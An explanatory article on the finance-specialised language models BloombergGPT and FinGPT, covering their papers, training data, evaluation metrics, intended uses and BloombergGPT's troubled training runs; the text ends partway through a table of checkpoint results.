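# BloombergGPT and FinGPT: finance-specialised language models in investment and risk work

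## Financial text, language models and the two projects

BloombergGPT and FinGPT are two attempts from 2023 to specialise a language model for finance. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, which is enough to let it classify documents, answer questions and write. Bloomberg, the financial data and media company in New York, trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text and never released it. FinGPT is an open-source project whose members cheaply adapt models that other organisations have trained and published to work in finance.

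### The two papers

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. All nine authors worked at Bloomberg, in New York or Toronto, and one, Mark Dredze, also had a post at Johns Hopkins University. The paper came out on 30 March 2023, and its last revision, dated 21 December 2023, includes "Training Chronicles", an appendix on how the training went. About half of the training text came from Bloomberg's own archive of financial documents. Wu and colleagues reported that the model performed better than open models of similar size on financial tasks and comparably on general ones.

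FinGPT followed in June. Yang, Liu and Wang (2023), of Columbia University and New York University's Shanghai campus, introduced it in *FinGPT* and published their code through the AI4Finance Foundation, a non-profit that had already released open tools for automated trading. They objected that Bloomberg had trained on an archive nobody else could access, and that outsiders could see too little of the data or the training procedure. The complaint about procedure is overstated, since Wu and colleagues published the model's architecture, its training settings and the points at which they intervened when progress stalled. They did keep the data and the model closed, explaining that anyone who holds a model's parameters can extract long passages of its training text, so a release might give away the archive to which Bloomberg sells access.

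Yang and colleagues also objected to the cost. They multiplied 1.3 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do the training) by a cloud rate of $2.30 an hour and estimated that BloombergGPT cost about $3 million, against less than $300 for one FinGPT adaptation. But 1.3 million hours was Bloomberg's whole computing budget, including a reserve of about 30% for failures and restarts. The final run used 512 GPUs for about 53 days, or some 650,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $1.5 million at the same rate. The $300 also covers only the last step, adapting a model whose expensive early training someone else has already paid for. The gap is still very large for a firm with no model of its own, the kind of firm Yang and colleagues had in mind.

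### The Terminal and the text investors read

Bloomberg's archive comes from the Bloomberg Terminal, a computer system that banks, funds and other firms subscribe to. CRL, a consortium of research libraries, lists its contents as live and historical market data, news, price quotes and messaging. Portland State University's student guide, *Bloomberg Terminal*, also lists research, analytics and tools for executing trades. The amount of data has become a problem, as weather forecasts, shipping logs and details of private loans now sit beside share prices. "You miss things, or it takes too long," Shawn Edwards, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, told *Wired*, in a report reposted in Slashdot's *The Bloomberg Terminal Is Getting an AI Makeover*.

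A database query can deal with the numbers. Language models matter for the text, which comes in several kinds:

- Filings are the financial statements that public companies prepare for regulators. In the United States these include the annual 10-K and the quarterly 10-Q, which the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes in its online database, EDGAR. They are long, full of tables, and mostly in PDF.
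- Press releases carry a company's own announcements in the style of a news story.
- On earnings calls, executives present the quarter's results to analysts and take questions. Analysts often work from transcripts, which speech recognition produces and people sometimes correct.
- News ranges from long articles to wires such as Bloomberg First Word, which sends out short items in real time.
- Social media posts are quick and noisy, and often name a company only by its ticker symbol, such as AAPL for Apple.

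Yang and colleagues give three reasons why financial text is difficult for a model. News is most valuable in the short time before prices absorb it. New text arrives every day, which is too often to retrain a large model each time. Most of the text is irrelevant to any given decision.

Financial sentiment means whether a text is good, bad or neutral news for an investor, which its everyday tone does not reliably show. Wu and colleagues give the example of a headline saying that a company will cut 10,000 jobs. Most readers would call that bad news, but the share price may rise.

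### How a language model is made and used

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. BloombergGPT has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and treats each digit of a number as a separate token, which Wu and colleagues hoped would help it handle numbers. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token, such as the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

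Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare each prediction with the actual next token. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Developers can use enormous amounts of text because nobody has to label it; the correct answer is always the next token. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on 569 billion tokens.

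After this stage, a model can continue text but has not been trained specifically to follow instructions. The National (2023) introduced BloombergGPT alongside ChatGPT, which is a little misleading because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on human feedback, while Wu and colleagues were still planning that sort of work.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as headlines labelled with the correct sentiment. It can change every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs less computation, freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices. Yang and colleagues used it to cut the number of parameters they trained from 6.17 billion to 3.67 million.

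In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples into the model's input before the new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. To test sentiment, Wu and colleagues supplied five sentences, each with a question about its sentiment and the correct answer, and then a sixth sentence with only the question. In the simplest version of the test, they took as the model's answer whichever of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" it gave the highest probability of coming next.

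A model's pretraining data ends at a certain date. BloombergGPT's financial documents run from March 2007 to July 2022. When Wu and colleagues asked several models to name chief executives, GPT-NeoX, an open general-purpose model, named Michael Corbat for Citigroup, although he had left the job in 2021. For Silicon Valley Bank it gave three different names, all wrong. These three names are hallucinations, fluent statements that neither the sources nor the facts support. Retrieval helps with both outdated answers and hallucinations. A search program fetches relevant documents or data and adds them to the model's input with the question, so the model need not answer from memory.

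### FinBERT

Finance had specialised models before 2023, but each did one job. The older programs counted words from lists of positive and negative financial terms. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, adapted BERT, a Google language model with about 110 million parameters in the version used. Araci gave it extra pretraining on 46,143 Reuters documents and fine-tuned it on 3,101 labelled sentences. The resulting model classified 86% of sentences correctly, compared with 71% for the best earlier methods. Its most common mistake involved arithmetic. For example, it classified a fall in a company's pre-tax loss from €2.2 million to €0.3 million as negative.

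### Weighted F1

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when one class dominates, as neutral sentences do in financial news. The Financial PhraseBank, which Araci used to train and test FinBERT, holds 4,845 sentences from news stories. Sixteen people with a background in finance or business labelled the sentences by their likely effect on the share price. About 59% are neutral, 28% positive and 12% negative. Most published scores on such data are therefore F1 scores.

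The table below shows invented results for 100 headlines in roughly those proportions.

| True label | Predicted positive | Predicted neutral | Predicted negative | Total | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 | 62.5 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| Neutral | 10 | 48 | 2 | 60 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Negative | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

Precision measures false alarms. The model predicted "positive" 32 times (20 + 10 + 2) and was right 20 times, so its precision on that class is 62.5%. Recall measures missed cases: of the 28 headlines that really were positive it caught 20, or 71.4%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low. Weighted F1 then averages the classes by their size:

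0.28 × 66.7 + 0.60 × 80.0 + 0.12 × 60.0 = 73.9

Macro F1, which Araci used, gives every class the same weight and comes to 68.9 here. Comparing a macro score from one paper with a weighted score from another means little.

A program that answered "neutral" to all 100 headlines would have an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 would be 75 on the neutral class and zero on the other two, for a weighted F1 of 45 and a macro F1 of 25. Weighted F1 thus penalises a model fairly lightly for ignoring the rare classes, and bad news is the rarest class here. BloombergGPT had a weighted F1 of 51 on a test that Wu and colleagues drew from the PhraseBank, only six points above the 45 in this example.

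A score of 100 is not a sensible target, because the annotators agreed unanimously on only 2,262 of the 4,845 sentences. They could nearly always tell positive from negative, but they agreed only about 75% of the time on positive versus neutral, because companies describe ordinary announcements in cheerful terms. A model that scored far above the rate at which people agree would probably have learned the habits of one set of annotators.

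### Train, adapt or connect

A firm that wants a language model for financial work can train its own, adapt an open one, or connect a general-purpose model, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, to good data. Most firms cannot afford to train a model from scratch, and they could not buy the documents that Bloomberg's analysts had collected over forty years. Adapting an open model is cheap enough to repeat as markets change, but the result depends on the quality of the base model. A firm that uses a general-purpose model does no training, but it must make sure that its search finds the right filing and that it is entitled to use it.

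The value of a finance-specialised model depends largely on whether pretraining on financial text gives it anything that a strong general model, with the right documents in its input, would lack. Early results on small models were mixed. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020), in *FinBERT*, a second and separate model of that name from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that pretraining on a large body of financial communications improved sentiment classification over ordinary BERT. Araci had found almost no improvement, with accuracy of 86% with the extra Reuters pretraining and 85% without it, and a macro F1 of 0.84 both times. Araci's preferred explanation was that there was little left to gain, since plain BERT, once fine-tuned, already classified 96% of the sentences on which all annotators agreed correctly. That is plausible, but if so, the test was too easy to show whether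 financial pretraining helps.

Bloomberg has since built a Terminal product, ASKB, around other developers' models. The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal* reported that this conversational interface runs on a mixture of commercial and open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Several AI agents search Bloomberg's data, news and research in parallel, and the answers cite their source documents. Clients can also upload their own documents, according to The DESK's *Bloomberg Terminal gains conversational AI interface*. Bloomberg's Dutch press release *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026) announced general availability on 15 October 2026, three and a half years after the BloombergGPT paper.

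## What the models were meant to do

In its March 2023 announcement, reprinted by LiquidityFinder, Bloomberg wrote that BloombergGPT would improve language tasks the company already carried out, such as judging sentiment, finding names, classifying news and answering questions. In Institutional Investor's *The Bloomberg Terminal Just Got a ChatGPT Style Upgrade*, Gideon Mann, Bloomberg's head of machine learning product and research, spoke of a "data deluge" facing investors. Bloomberg planned to address this by simplifying queries on the Terminal.

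The FinGPT team had much wider aims. Yang and colleagues listed twelve potential applications, including automated investment advice, fraud detection and merger forecasting, but tested none of them. In a second paper, *Data-centric FinGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated three: automated advice, trading signals and help with programming.

### Four levels of consequence

The damage a wrong answer can do depends on how much checking stands between it and a trade or a loan. The uses of both models fall into four levels:

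- Finding information: the output is a name, a figure or a query that the user can check against the source.
- Summarising: the output condenses a text, and a reader who relies on it will not see what it left out.
- Recommending: the output favours a decision, such as buying a share, but a person still decides.
- Acting: a program carries out the output, for instance by placing an order, and nobody reads it first.

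| Use | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BloombergGPT** | | | | |
| Writing queries | A plain request for data | A query in Bloomberg's own language | Terminal user | Finding |
| Finding names | A sentence from news, a filing or a transcript | People, organisations and places | Data analyst | Finding |
| Linking companies to tickers | A text that mentions companies | Ticker symbols | News reader, through a search program | Finding |
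| Answering questions over reports | An earnings report and a question | A figure | Analyst | Finding |
| Sentiment towards a company or country | A story, post or transcript, and a named target | Positive, neutral or negative | Analyst or investor | Summarising |
| Suggesting headlines | A paragraph of news | A short headline | Journalist | Summarising |
| **FinGPT** | | | | |
| Robo-advice | News about a company | A summary and a view on the share price | Private investor | Recommending |
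| FinGPT-Forecaster | A ticker, a date, recent news and optional accounts | Good signs, concerns and a forecast for the next week | Private investor | Recommending |
| Low-code development | A description of a calculation | Program code | Developer at a trading firm | Recommending; acting once the code runs live |
| Sentiment for algorithmic trading | A news item | Positive, neutral or negative | Trading program | Acting |

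Wu and colleagues name the user in only a few cases, such as the journalists who would receive headline suggestions, so most of BloombergGPT's entries in the fourth column are inferred from the task.

Sentiment analysis appears at two levels, although the model does almost the same thing in both. An analyst who sees "negative" beside a story can read the story before acting, whereas a trading program sells automatically. Nothing in BloombergGPT's design would stop a firm from connecting its labels to an order system, so its level describes only its documented use.

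### Bloomberg's uses

Terminal users can retrieve data with Bloomberg Query Language (BQL), which Wu and colleagues call powerful but complex. Each class of security has its own fields and functions, and the user has to know their names. Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT three solved examples and then the request "Get me the last price and market cap for Apple". The model wrote:

`get(px_last,cur_mkt_cap) for(['AAPL US Equity'])`

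Here `px_last` is the last price, `cur_mkt_cap` is the current market capitalisation (the value of all the company's shares), and `AAPL US Equity` identifies Apple's shares on the US market. The user typed none of these codes. The database supplies the figures, so the model does not have to recall a price that changes every second. The model can still choose the wrong field or company, and the database would then return a correct figure that does not answer the user's question. Someone fluent in BQL would notice, but the people who most need this feature cannot read the query. Wu and colleagues printed five such conversions but did not measure how often the model gets them right.

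Finding company names in text and linking them to tickers makes the text searchable. Given the sentence "AAPL announced that they will stop using Intel chips in future products", the model has to produce AAPL and INTC, so that a search for INTC finds the story even though that ticker never appears in it. Bloomberg already had a program that did this. Wu and colleagues treated its output as the correct answers, so their test measures how closely BloombergGPT matches that program.

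The questions about reports come from a public dataset built on the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies. Each case includes text and at least one table. The questions follow one another as in a conversation, so the model has to work out what a follow-up refers to and then do the arithmetic. In another public test, the model answered yes-or-no questions about gold headlines, such as whether the price had gone up.

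One of the published examples shows why an editor has to read BloombergGPT's headline suggestions. The input was a report that the US housing market had lost 4.9% of its value in the second half of 2022, the largest percentage drop since the 2008 crisis. BloombergGPT generated the headline "Home Prices See Biggest Drop in 15 Years". The total value of a market is not the same as the prices of homes, and the number 15 does not appear in the input. The second half of 2022 was 14 years after the second half of 2008.

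### Why finance needs its own labels

People choose the labels used to train and test a model on sentiment. A model trained on film reviews and everyday conversation would label the headline about 10,000 job cuts negative, which fits the ordinary meaning of the words but could be the wrong answer for an investor.

Even within finance there is no single right label. Bloomberg's annotators worked to several definitions:

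- For a company, "positive" means that the text is likely to raise investors' long-term confidence in it.
- For environmental and social news, it means good news about the company's policies in those areas, whatever the effect on investors.
- For a country, it means that the story points to growth in the economy.

The job cuts could be positive under the definition for companies, negative under the one for social policy, and neutral for a country whose economy they would barely affect. Wu and colleagues therefore name a company in the question and ask for the sentiment towards it. For example, a story about a lost contract is bad for one firm and good for the competitor that won it.

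Such labels are expensive. Two annotators, either Bloomberg's financial experts or outside workers, judged each example, a third broke ties, and the team discarded ambiguous cases. Labelling names in text takes the same care. Wu and colleagues illustrated this with an invented headline, "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". An annotator must decide whether the news agency counts as a name in the story, whether Twitter is a company or a product, and whether China is a place or a government. Users cannot expect a model to follow the rules for these decisions unless they tell it what the rules are.

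Liu and colleagues labelled FinGPT's news data using share prices. A news item was positive if the company's share price rose by more than 2%, negative if it fell by more than 2%, and neutral otherwise. This method costs almost nothing, stays up to date, and gives the job-cuts headline a definite label. But a price moves for many reasons besides one article, and two contradictory articles about a company on the same day can receive the same label. Bloomberg's annotators judged what a text implied for investors, while FinGPT's labels record what happened to the share price, so FinGPT's version of sentiment analysis is already partly a forecast.

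### FinGPT's uses

Liu and colleagues define a robo-advisor as an automated service that offers personal investment advice based on the user's goals and tolerance for risk. Their demonstration was much narrower. They told the model that it was a trading machine in a virtual environment, and that its suggestions were for academic purposes only and would affect nobody's life. They then asked it to summarise news about Apple from 3 March 2023 and analyse where the share price might go. FinGPT's response included the news that Morgan Stanley had raised its price target and that Apple's cloud chief was leaving. It ended with the assessment that the trend "could be positive" and also "could be volatile".

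Liu and colleagues presented this answer as professional-grade service. It fairly summarises the news and ends with a hedge. The prompts contained nothing about an investor's age, savings, existing holdings or attitude to losses, so the answer could not have been personalised. Columbia University's own later account, *Financial Generative Pre-trained Transformers (FinGPT)*, describes personalised assistants as a research goal of the early papers, separate from the experiments.

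In algorithmic trading, the model's answer triggers a trade. The program buys on a positive label and sells short on a negative one, taking a position that gains if the price falls. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation in which the program closed each position after five days. They argue that accuracy on positive and negative news matters most, because neutral labels lead to no trade. They add that traders can combine the signals with risk control, so any limit on losses has to come from outside the model. Weighted F1, by contrast, depends mostly on the large neutral class.

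Low-code development means building software with little hand-written code. Liu and colleagues applied it to factors, which are measurable characteristics of shares, such as a recent price trend, that trading firms use to predict returns. FinGPT can write the code for known factors and propose new ones, and a developer can test both before using them. However, once a firm runs a factor in a live system, a mistake that survived testing will affect every trade that depends on the factor.

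FinGPT-Forecaster came out in November 2023, according to a copy of the project's documentation in Trendshift's *AI prompts*, which calls it a milestone for AI robo-advisors. The slides of a May 2024 talk, *keynote FinGPT*, call it the future of such services. The code of the demo, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows how it works:

1. The user enters a ticker and a date, chooses between one and four weeks of past news, and decides whether to include the latest quarterly accounts.
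2. The program downloads share prices, a company profile and news from public data services. For each week, it picks up to five news items at random.
3. It combines these in a prompt that asks for two to four positive developments, as many concerns, and a prediction for the coming week.
4. A version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, writes the answer. The developers had adapted it with LoRA on a year of data about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index.

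Because the program picks news at random, two users who ask the same question on the same day can get opposite forecasts, as the developers warn. They do not mention another weakness, which is that the program introduces every company to the model with the same text, as "a leading entity" in its sector and a "dominant force" that continues to innovate. The prompt therefore gives a failing retailer the same praise as Apple before asking for a balanced view.

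FinGPT's documentation describes learning a user's investing habits and aversion to risk as the key technology that BloombergGPT lacks. FinGPT's Forecaster takes neither as input. Its successor, AI4Finance Foundation's *FinRobot Forecaster*, performs the same task with a general-purpose OpenAI model instead of the adapted Llama. Its developers warn that randomly chosen news can strongly bias the results.

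Every one of these tools carries a disclaimer. Yang and colleagues write that nothing in their work is financial advice, and Liu and colleagues say that FinGPT only gives users the data and tools to train their own models. These disclaimers may matter in law, but a forecast that a share will rise next week still works as a recommendation to its reader, who also depends on the model to have processed the news correctly. Djagba and Odinakachukwu (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications*, found FinGPT strong at classification but much weaker at answering questions and summarising, the skills a sound recommendation depends on.

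### What could feed a risk system

Neither founding paper presents a validated risk-management system. Validation would require developers to compare the system's estimates of a defined risk, such as the chance that a borrower defaults, with what later happened. Yang and colleagues give risk management one line in their list of potential applications. Wu and colleagues do not test it, but several of their tasks produce information that a risk team could use.

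Of the tasks used to test BloombergGPT, finding names in credit agreements is the closest to risk work. One of the public datasets consists of loan and other financial agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which its creators gathered for assessing credit risk. A bank that extracts the parties from thousands of agreements can add up how much it stands to lose if one group of companies fails. The test covers only part of that work, because the model labels people, organisations and places but does not identify which organisation is the borrower and which is the guarantor. Wu and colleagues also removed every sentence without a name, because models have difficulty learning from a few examples that a sentence may contain no names. Real contracts contain many such sentences, so the test does not show how often the model would invent a party in a clause that has none.

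Matching company names in the news to tickers could connect stories to the companies a bank has lent to or invested in, although a private borrower has no ticker. Negative sentiment towards a company or a country could prompt an analyst to review a loan or a credit limit. Answers to questions about earnings reports could supply the figures for a debt ratio. BloombergGPT would provide only an input in each case, and a person or a separate model would still have to estimate the risk.

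### Uses that others ascribed to the models

Later descriptions often credit the models with more. The National reported that BloombergGPT would help users make risk assessments. *Several categories of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), a short survey, lists managing portfolios and spotting abnormalities among the abilities of finance models, then gives BloombergGPT and FinGPT as examples. Neither founding paper contains a test of either ability.

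In *A comprehensive survey on integrating large language models with knowledge-based methods*, Yang, Some and colleagues (2025) present BloombergGPT as a real-world case study and attribute risk assessment, portfolio management and fraud detection to it. They infer these uses from the model's design and training data, but the training data are a poor basis for the inference. The FinGPT team describes fraud detection as recognising suspicious patterns in transactions, and BloombergGPT was trained on web pages, news, filings, press releases and general text, with no collection of payment records. FinGPT's 34 sources, which are news sites, social media, filings and research datasets, also lack payment records. Portfolio management requires an investor's holdings and limits, and a measure of how the assets move together. Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT none of these in any test they published.

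## Training a finance model from scratch: BloombergGPT

Training a language model from scratch requires collecting text, splitting it into tokens, choosing the model's size and keeping the training stable for weeks. Wu and colleagues documented each of these stages for BloombergGPT, including the runs that failed.

### FinPile

Bloomberg's team assembled FinPile, 363 billion tokens of English financial documents dated March 2007 to July 2022, from the company's archive. They added 345 billion tokens from three public collections. They stripped out markup and templates and removed duplicates within each collection.

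| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all training text |
|---|---|---|
| **FinPile** | **363.5** | **51.3%** |
| Web pages from financially relevant sites | 297.8 | 42.0% |
| News, apart from Bloomberg's own articles | 37.6 | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14.5 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 8.6 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| **Public collections** | **345.4** | **48.7%** |
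| The Pile | 184 | 25.9% |
| C4 | 138 | 19.5% |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 3.3% |
| **Total** | **708.9** | **100%** |

The Pile mixes 22 sources, including books, computer code, scientific papers and court opinions. C4 is a cleaned crawl of the general web. The team added a copy of Wikipedia from July 2022 because the copies in The Pile and C4 were out of date.

Crawled web pages make up 42% of all the training text, while Bloomberg's own writing makes up 0.7%. Those pages, which other people had put online, make up more than four-fifths of FinPile, the archive that Bloomberg kept private. Bloomberg's contribution was largely to choose them. Its crawler covered only sites with financially relevant information, and staff had kept track of sources, dates and usage rights. A rival could crawl many of the same sites today but would struggle to recover what they showed in 2009.

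FinPile is weighted towards recent years, with two-thirds of its tokens dating from 2015 or later. The imbalance is worst for company filings, where 2007 to 2013 together contribute 0.7 billion tokens and 2015 alone contributes 1.6 billion. BloombergGPT was therefore trained on very few of the accounts that companies filed during the 2008 financial crisis, which matters to anyone who wants a model to recognise a company in trouble.

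The public half of the training data included the Pile, which contains Books3, a collection of about 190,000 books. Books3 supplied 3% of the training tokens, more than four times as much as Bloomberg's own writing. A group of authors led by Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, sued Bloomberg for copyright infringement. *Bloomberg Can't Nix Mike Huckabee's IP Suit Over AI Training* (Kim, 2025) reported that a federal judge in New York had refused to dismiss the case because she needed a fuller record of the facts to decide whether the fair use defence applied. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, the judge cited Bloomberg's own research paper as a source on the company's use of Books3. She allowed the two sides to start gathering evidence in January 2026, and Bloomberg then filed an answer that mainly denies the allegations or pleads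 a lack of knowledge. A team that downloads a popular public dataset needs its own legal review of the contents.

### The tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Bloomberg's team trained a new one with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, while many models of the time reused older vocabularies of about 50,000. It is a Unigram tokenizer, which stores a probability for each token and can choose the most probable way to split a sentence. The more common type builds tokens by applying a fixed list of merges. The team trained the tokenizer on The Pile, so its vocabulary reflects general English, code and science more than finance.

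With a larger vocabulary, a text needs fewer tokens, because long words and even short phrases can have their own token. But each token then takes more bits to identify. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens it takes log₂(*V*) bits, which is 15.6 for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 17 for 131,072. The team encoded the whole of C4 with vocabularies of between 25,000 and 550,000 tokens and looked for the smallest total number of bits. The best size was about 125,000, which they rounded up to 2¹⁷, or 131,072. At this size, the table of token representations has about 1 billion parameters, 2% of the model.

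The larger vocabulary reduced the computation needed for training, which grows with the number of tokens. The tokenizers of the open models BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and OPT produced 13% to 26% more tokens than BloombergGPT's from the same public text, and 10% to 12% more from an early version of FinPile.

BloombergGPT's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so "2310" always becomes 2, 3, 1 and 0. The same ten tokens cover every number, and each digit's position shows its value. A tokenizer with no special rule for numbers might instead treat "2310" as a single token, or split it into "23" and "10" or "231" and "0", depending on which strings were common in the text used to build its vocabulary. Two numbers that differ by one can then have no tokens in common, and the model has to learn about each separately. Splitting digits makes long numbers take more tokens, but this disadvantage seems to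 have been small, because filings averaged 5.4 characters per token, compared with 4.9 for FinPile as a whole.

There is little evidence that tokenizing each digit separately helped. Wu and colleagues ranked the tokenizer second among the causes of BloombergGPT's results, after the data and ahead of the architecture, but they listed its effect as something they had yet to study. On a general test of multi-step arithmetic, BloombergGPT answered 1.2% of questions correctly, compared with 0.4% for GPT-NeoX and OPT and 0% for BLOOM. Even if separate digits made arithmetic easier to learn, BloombergGPT did not learn it, so ordinary software is a better choice for calculating a ratio from a balance sheet.

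### Why 50 billion parameters

The team had a budget of 1.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs, and had to decide how large a model to spend it on. For a fixed budget, size and data compete. A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a team that doubles the parameters can afford only half as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, studied this trade-off and concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their rule takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to demonstrate it. It is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so a team with four times the computing power should train a model twice as large on twice as much text.

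Wu and colleagues applied the rule to their own budget:

1. To fit the model into memory, the software discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when it needed them. This added a third to the work, so the team counted only three-quarters of the budget, or 975,000 GPU-hours.
2. Each GPU averaged 102 trillion operations a second in the final run. At that speed 975,000 hours give about 3.6 × 10²³ operations.
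3. The team fitted lines to the results that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. One method gave parameters = 10^(0.498 × log₁₀(operations) − 1.004) and tokens = 10^(0.502 × log₁₀(operations) + 0.229). Both multipliers are close to one half, so parameters and tokens each grow with roughly the square root of the computation.
4. The formulas called for 53 billion parameters and 1.11 trillion tokens. A second method of Hoffmann and colleagues gave 50 billion and 1.18 trillion.

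The team had only 709 billion tokens, less than two-thirds of the 1.11 trillion the rule called for. More general text was easy to find, but FinPile could not grow much, and they wanted it to make up at least half of the mixture. With 1.11 trillion tokens, it would have made up only a third. They could also have trained on the same text more than once, but their calculation assumed a single pass. They therefore chose the largest model they could train on all 709 billion tokens while keeping about 30% of the budget in reserve. It had about 50 billion parameters, which was also close to what the rule recommended.

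The total of 50.6 billion parameters follows from the model's depth and width. BloombergGPT has 70 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of 7,680 numbers. A published formula for balancing depth and width suggested 7,510 for 70 layers, but the team rounded up so that the list would divide evenly among each layer's 40 attention heads, which work in parallel. The architecture otherwise closely follows BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

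The half-and-half mixture thus had a large influence on the design, and it rested on judgement. In an interview, Snorkel AI's *Bloomberg's Gideon Mann on the power of domain specialist LLMs* (2023), Mann said that the team had no good way of deciding how many passes to make over Wikipedia or the financial data. A team with only 50 billion tokens of its own documents would face a harder choice, because keeping them at half of the mixture would limit training to 100 billion tokens in total, far too few for a model of this size.

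The Chinchilla rule also covers only the compute used in training. A smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it, so a firm that expects heavy use may do better to train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. In slides for a workshop at Columbia in May 2023, Wu and colleagues noted that Meta had done this with LLaMA, an open model family released that year.

### The run in date order

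The team rented 64 eight-GPU machines from Amazon's cloud service, 512 GPUs in all. Each GPU has 40 gigabytes of memory, and BloombergGPT's parameters alone take up about 200 gigabytes at full precision. The software therefore split the model across 128 GPUs and trained four copies in parallel.

Each training step used one batch of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The software calculated the gradient, which shows the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would lower the loss, and scaled that change by a setting called the learning rate. Every 300 steps it measured the validation loss, which is the average loss on text kept out of training. The team used about 105 million tokens from July 2022 for this, so the financial training text ended in June.

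The first run, v0, trained on FinPile month by month, starting with the oldest documents. The team expected users' documents to resemble the newest training text most closely, and they wanted newer facts to override older ones. As expected, the validation loss was much higher than the training loss, because the model was training on text from 2007 and the validation text came from 2022. But both losses had stopped falling after about a week, and the validation loss barely moved after step 20,000.

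The gap might have closed as training reached later years, but to find out, the team would have had to continue for weeks without being able to tell a harmless gap from a fault. After using roughly 90,000 GPU-hours, they abandoned the date order and shuffled the data. They never established that the date order caused the gap, because a fault they found in the next run may have affected this one too.

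Training on documents in date order is an obvious idea in finance, and a team trying it should probably start with a small model and validation text from several different years. Shuffling also has a disadvantage, because BloombergGPT was trained on articles from 2009 and 2022 in random order, without using their date stamps. If two articles named different chief executives for the same company, nothing marked the later one as current unless the text itself gave a date.

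### Rising gradients

With shuffled data, the validation loss of the next run, v1.0, fell much faster. After about 12,000 steps, or four and a half days, the gradients began to grow steadily, with occasional spikes, and the validation loss jumped during some of the spikes. Large gradients cause large changes to the parameters, which can undo what the model has learned.

The team tried four modified versions. They went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate, reduced the limit on the size of gradients, and used higher numerical precision in the last part of the calculation. Each time, the gradients started to grow again or looked as if they would.

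They then plotted the size of every component's parameters over time. All the components behaved normally except the first normalisation step in the first of the 70 layers. Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range, and it has its own multipliers, which training adjusts. These multipliers shrank until about step 12,000 and then suddenly began to grow.

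While investigating, the team found a bug in the software. It was applying weight decay, a slight pull towards zero that keeps parameters small, to the multipliers, which start at 1 and should not be decayed. The team believed this practice came from Google's published code for BERT, which other developers had copied. But the bug does not explain the failure, because weight decay would shrink the multipliers, and the cause of their sudden growth remained unknown.

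A team training its own model can record the size of each component's parameters from the start, since the total gradient showed that something was wrong but not where. It can also check inherited code line by line, even code that many successful models have used.

Mann told Snorkel AI that midway through the project the team learned from new research that BF16, a 16-bit number format, had apparently made BLOOM's training more stable. They then had to make sure that Amazon's service supported it.

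### Six stable weeks and a stall

The team gave up on v1 and started v2.0 from the beginning, with every cautious setting they could justify:

- They lowered the maximum learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00006, and approached it gradually over the first 1,800 steps.
- They cut the limit on the size of gradients from 1.0 to 0.3.
- They stopped applying weight decay to the normalisation multipliers.
- They added a normalisation step just after the table of token representations, close to where the trouble had started.
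- They used half-size batches for the first 7,200 steps.
- They shuffled the data fully and started from different random parameters.
- They calculated the final probabilities at full precision, and changed how the software scaled some of its starting values and internal calculations.

The new run was stable for 42 days, with one restart after 28 days because the cloud platform limits how long a job can last. The team could not say which of the changes had solved the problem. The fault took 12,000 steps to appear, so testing the changes one at a time would have taken about 55,000 GPU-hours per test. A team that copies the recipe therefore has reason to keep all of the changes.

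About 48 days into training, the team noticed that the validation loss had not improved for a week. They worried that a single month of text was too narrow a test, so they made a second validation set of the same size from the end of the shuffled training data, which the model had not yet reached. They also tested the model's general ability on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on part of BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

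| Step | Perplexity, July 2022 text | Perplexity, shuffled text | MMLU (% correct) | BIG-bench Hard (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,300 | 8.43 | 8.60 | 37.77 | 43.57 |
| 115,500 | 8.30 | 8.43 | 38.79 | 43.10 |
| 126,600 | 8.34 | 8.40 | 37.86 | 42.37 |
| 133,200 | 8.35 | 8.38 | 37.02 | 42.26 |

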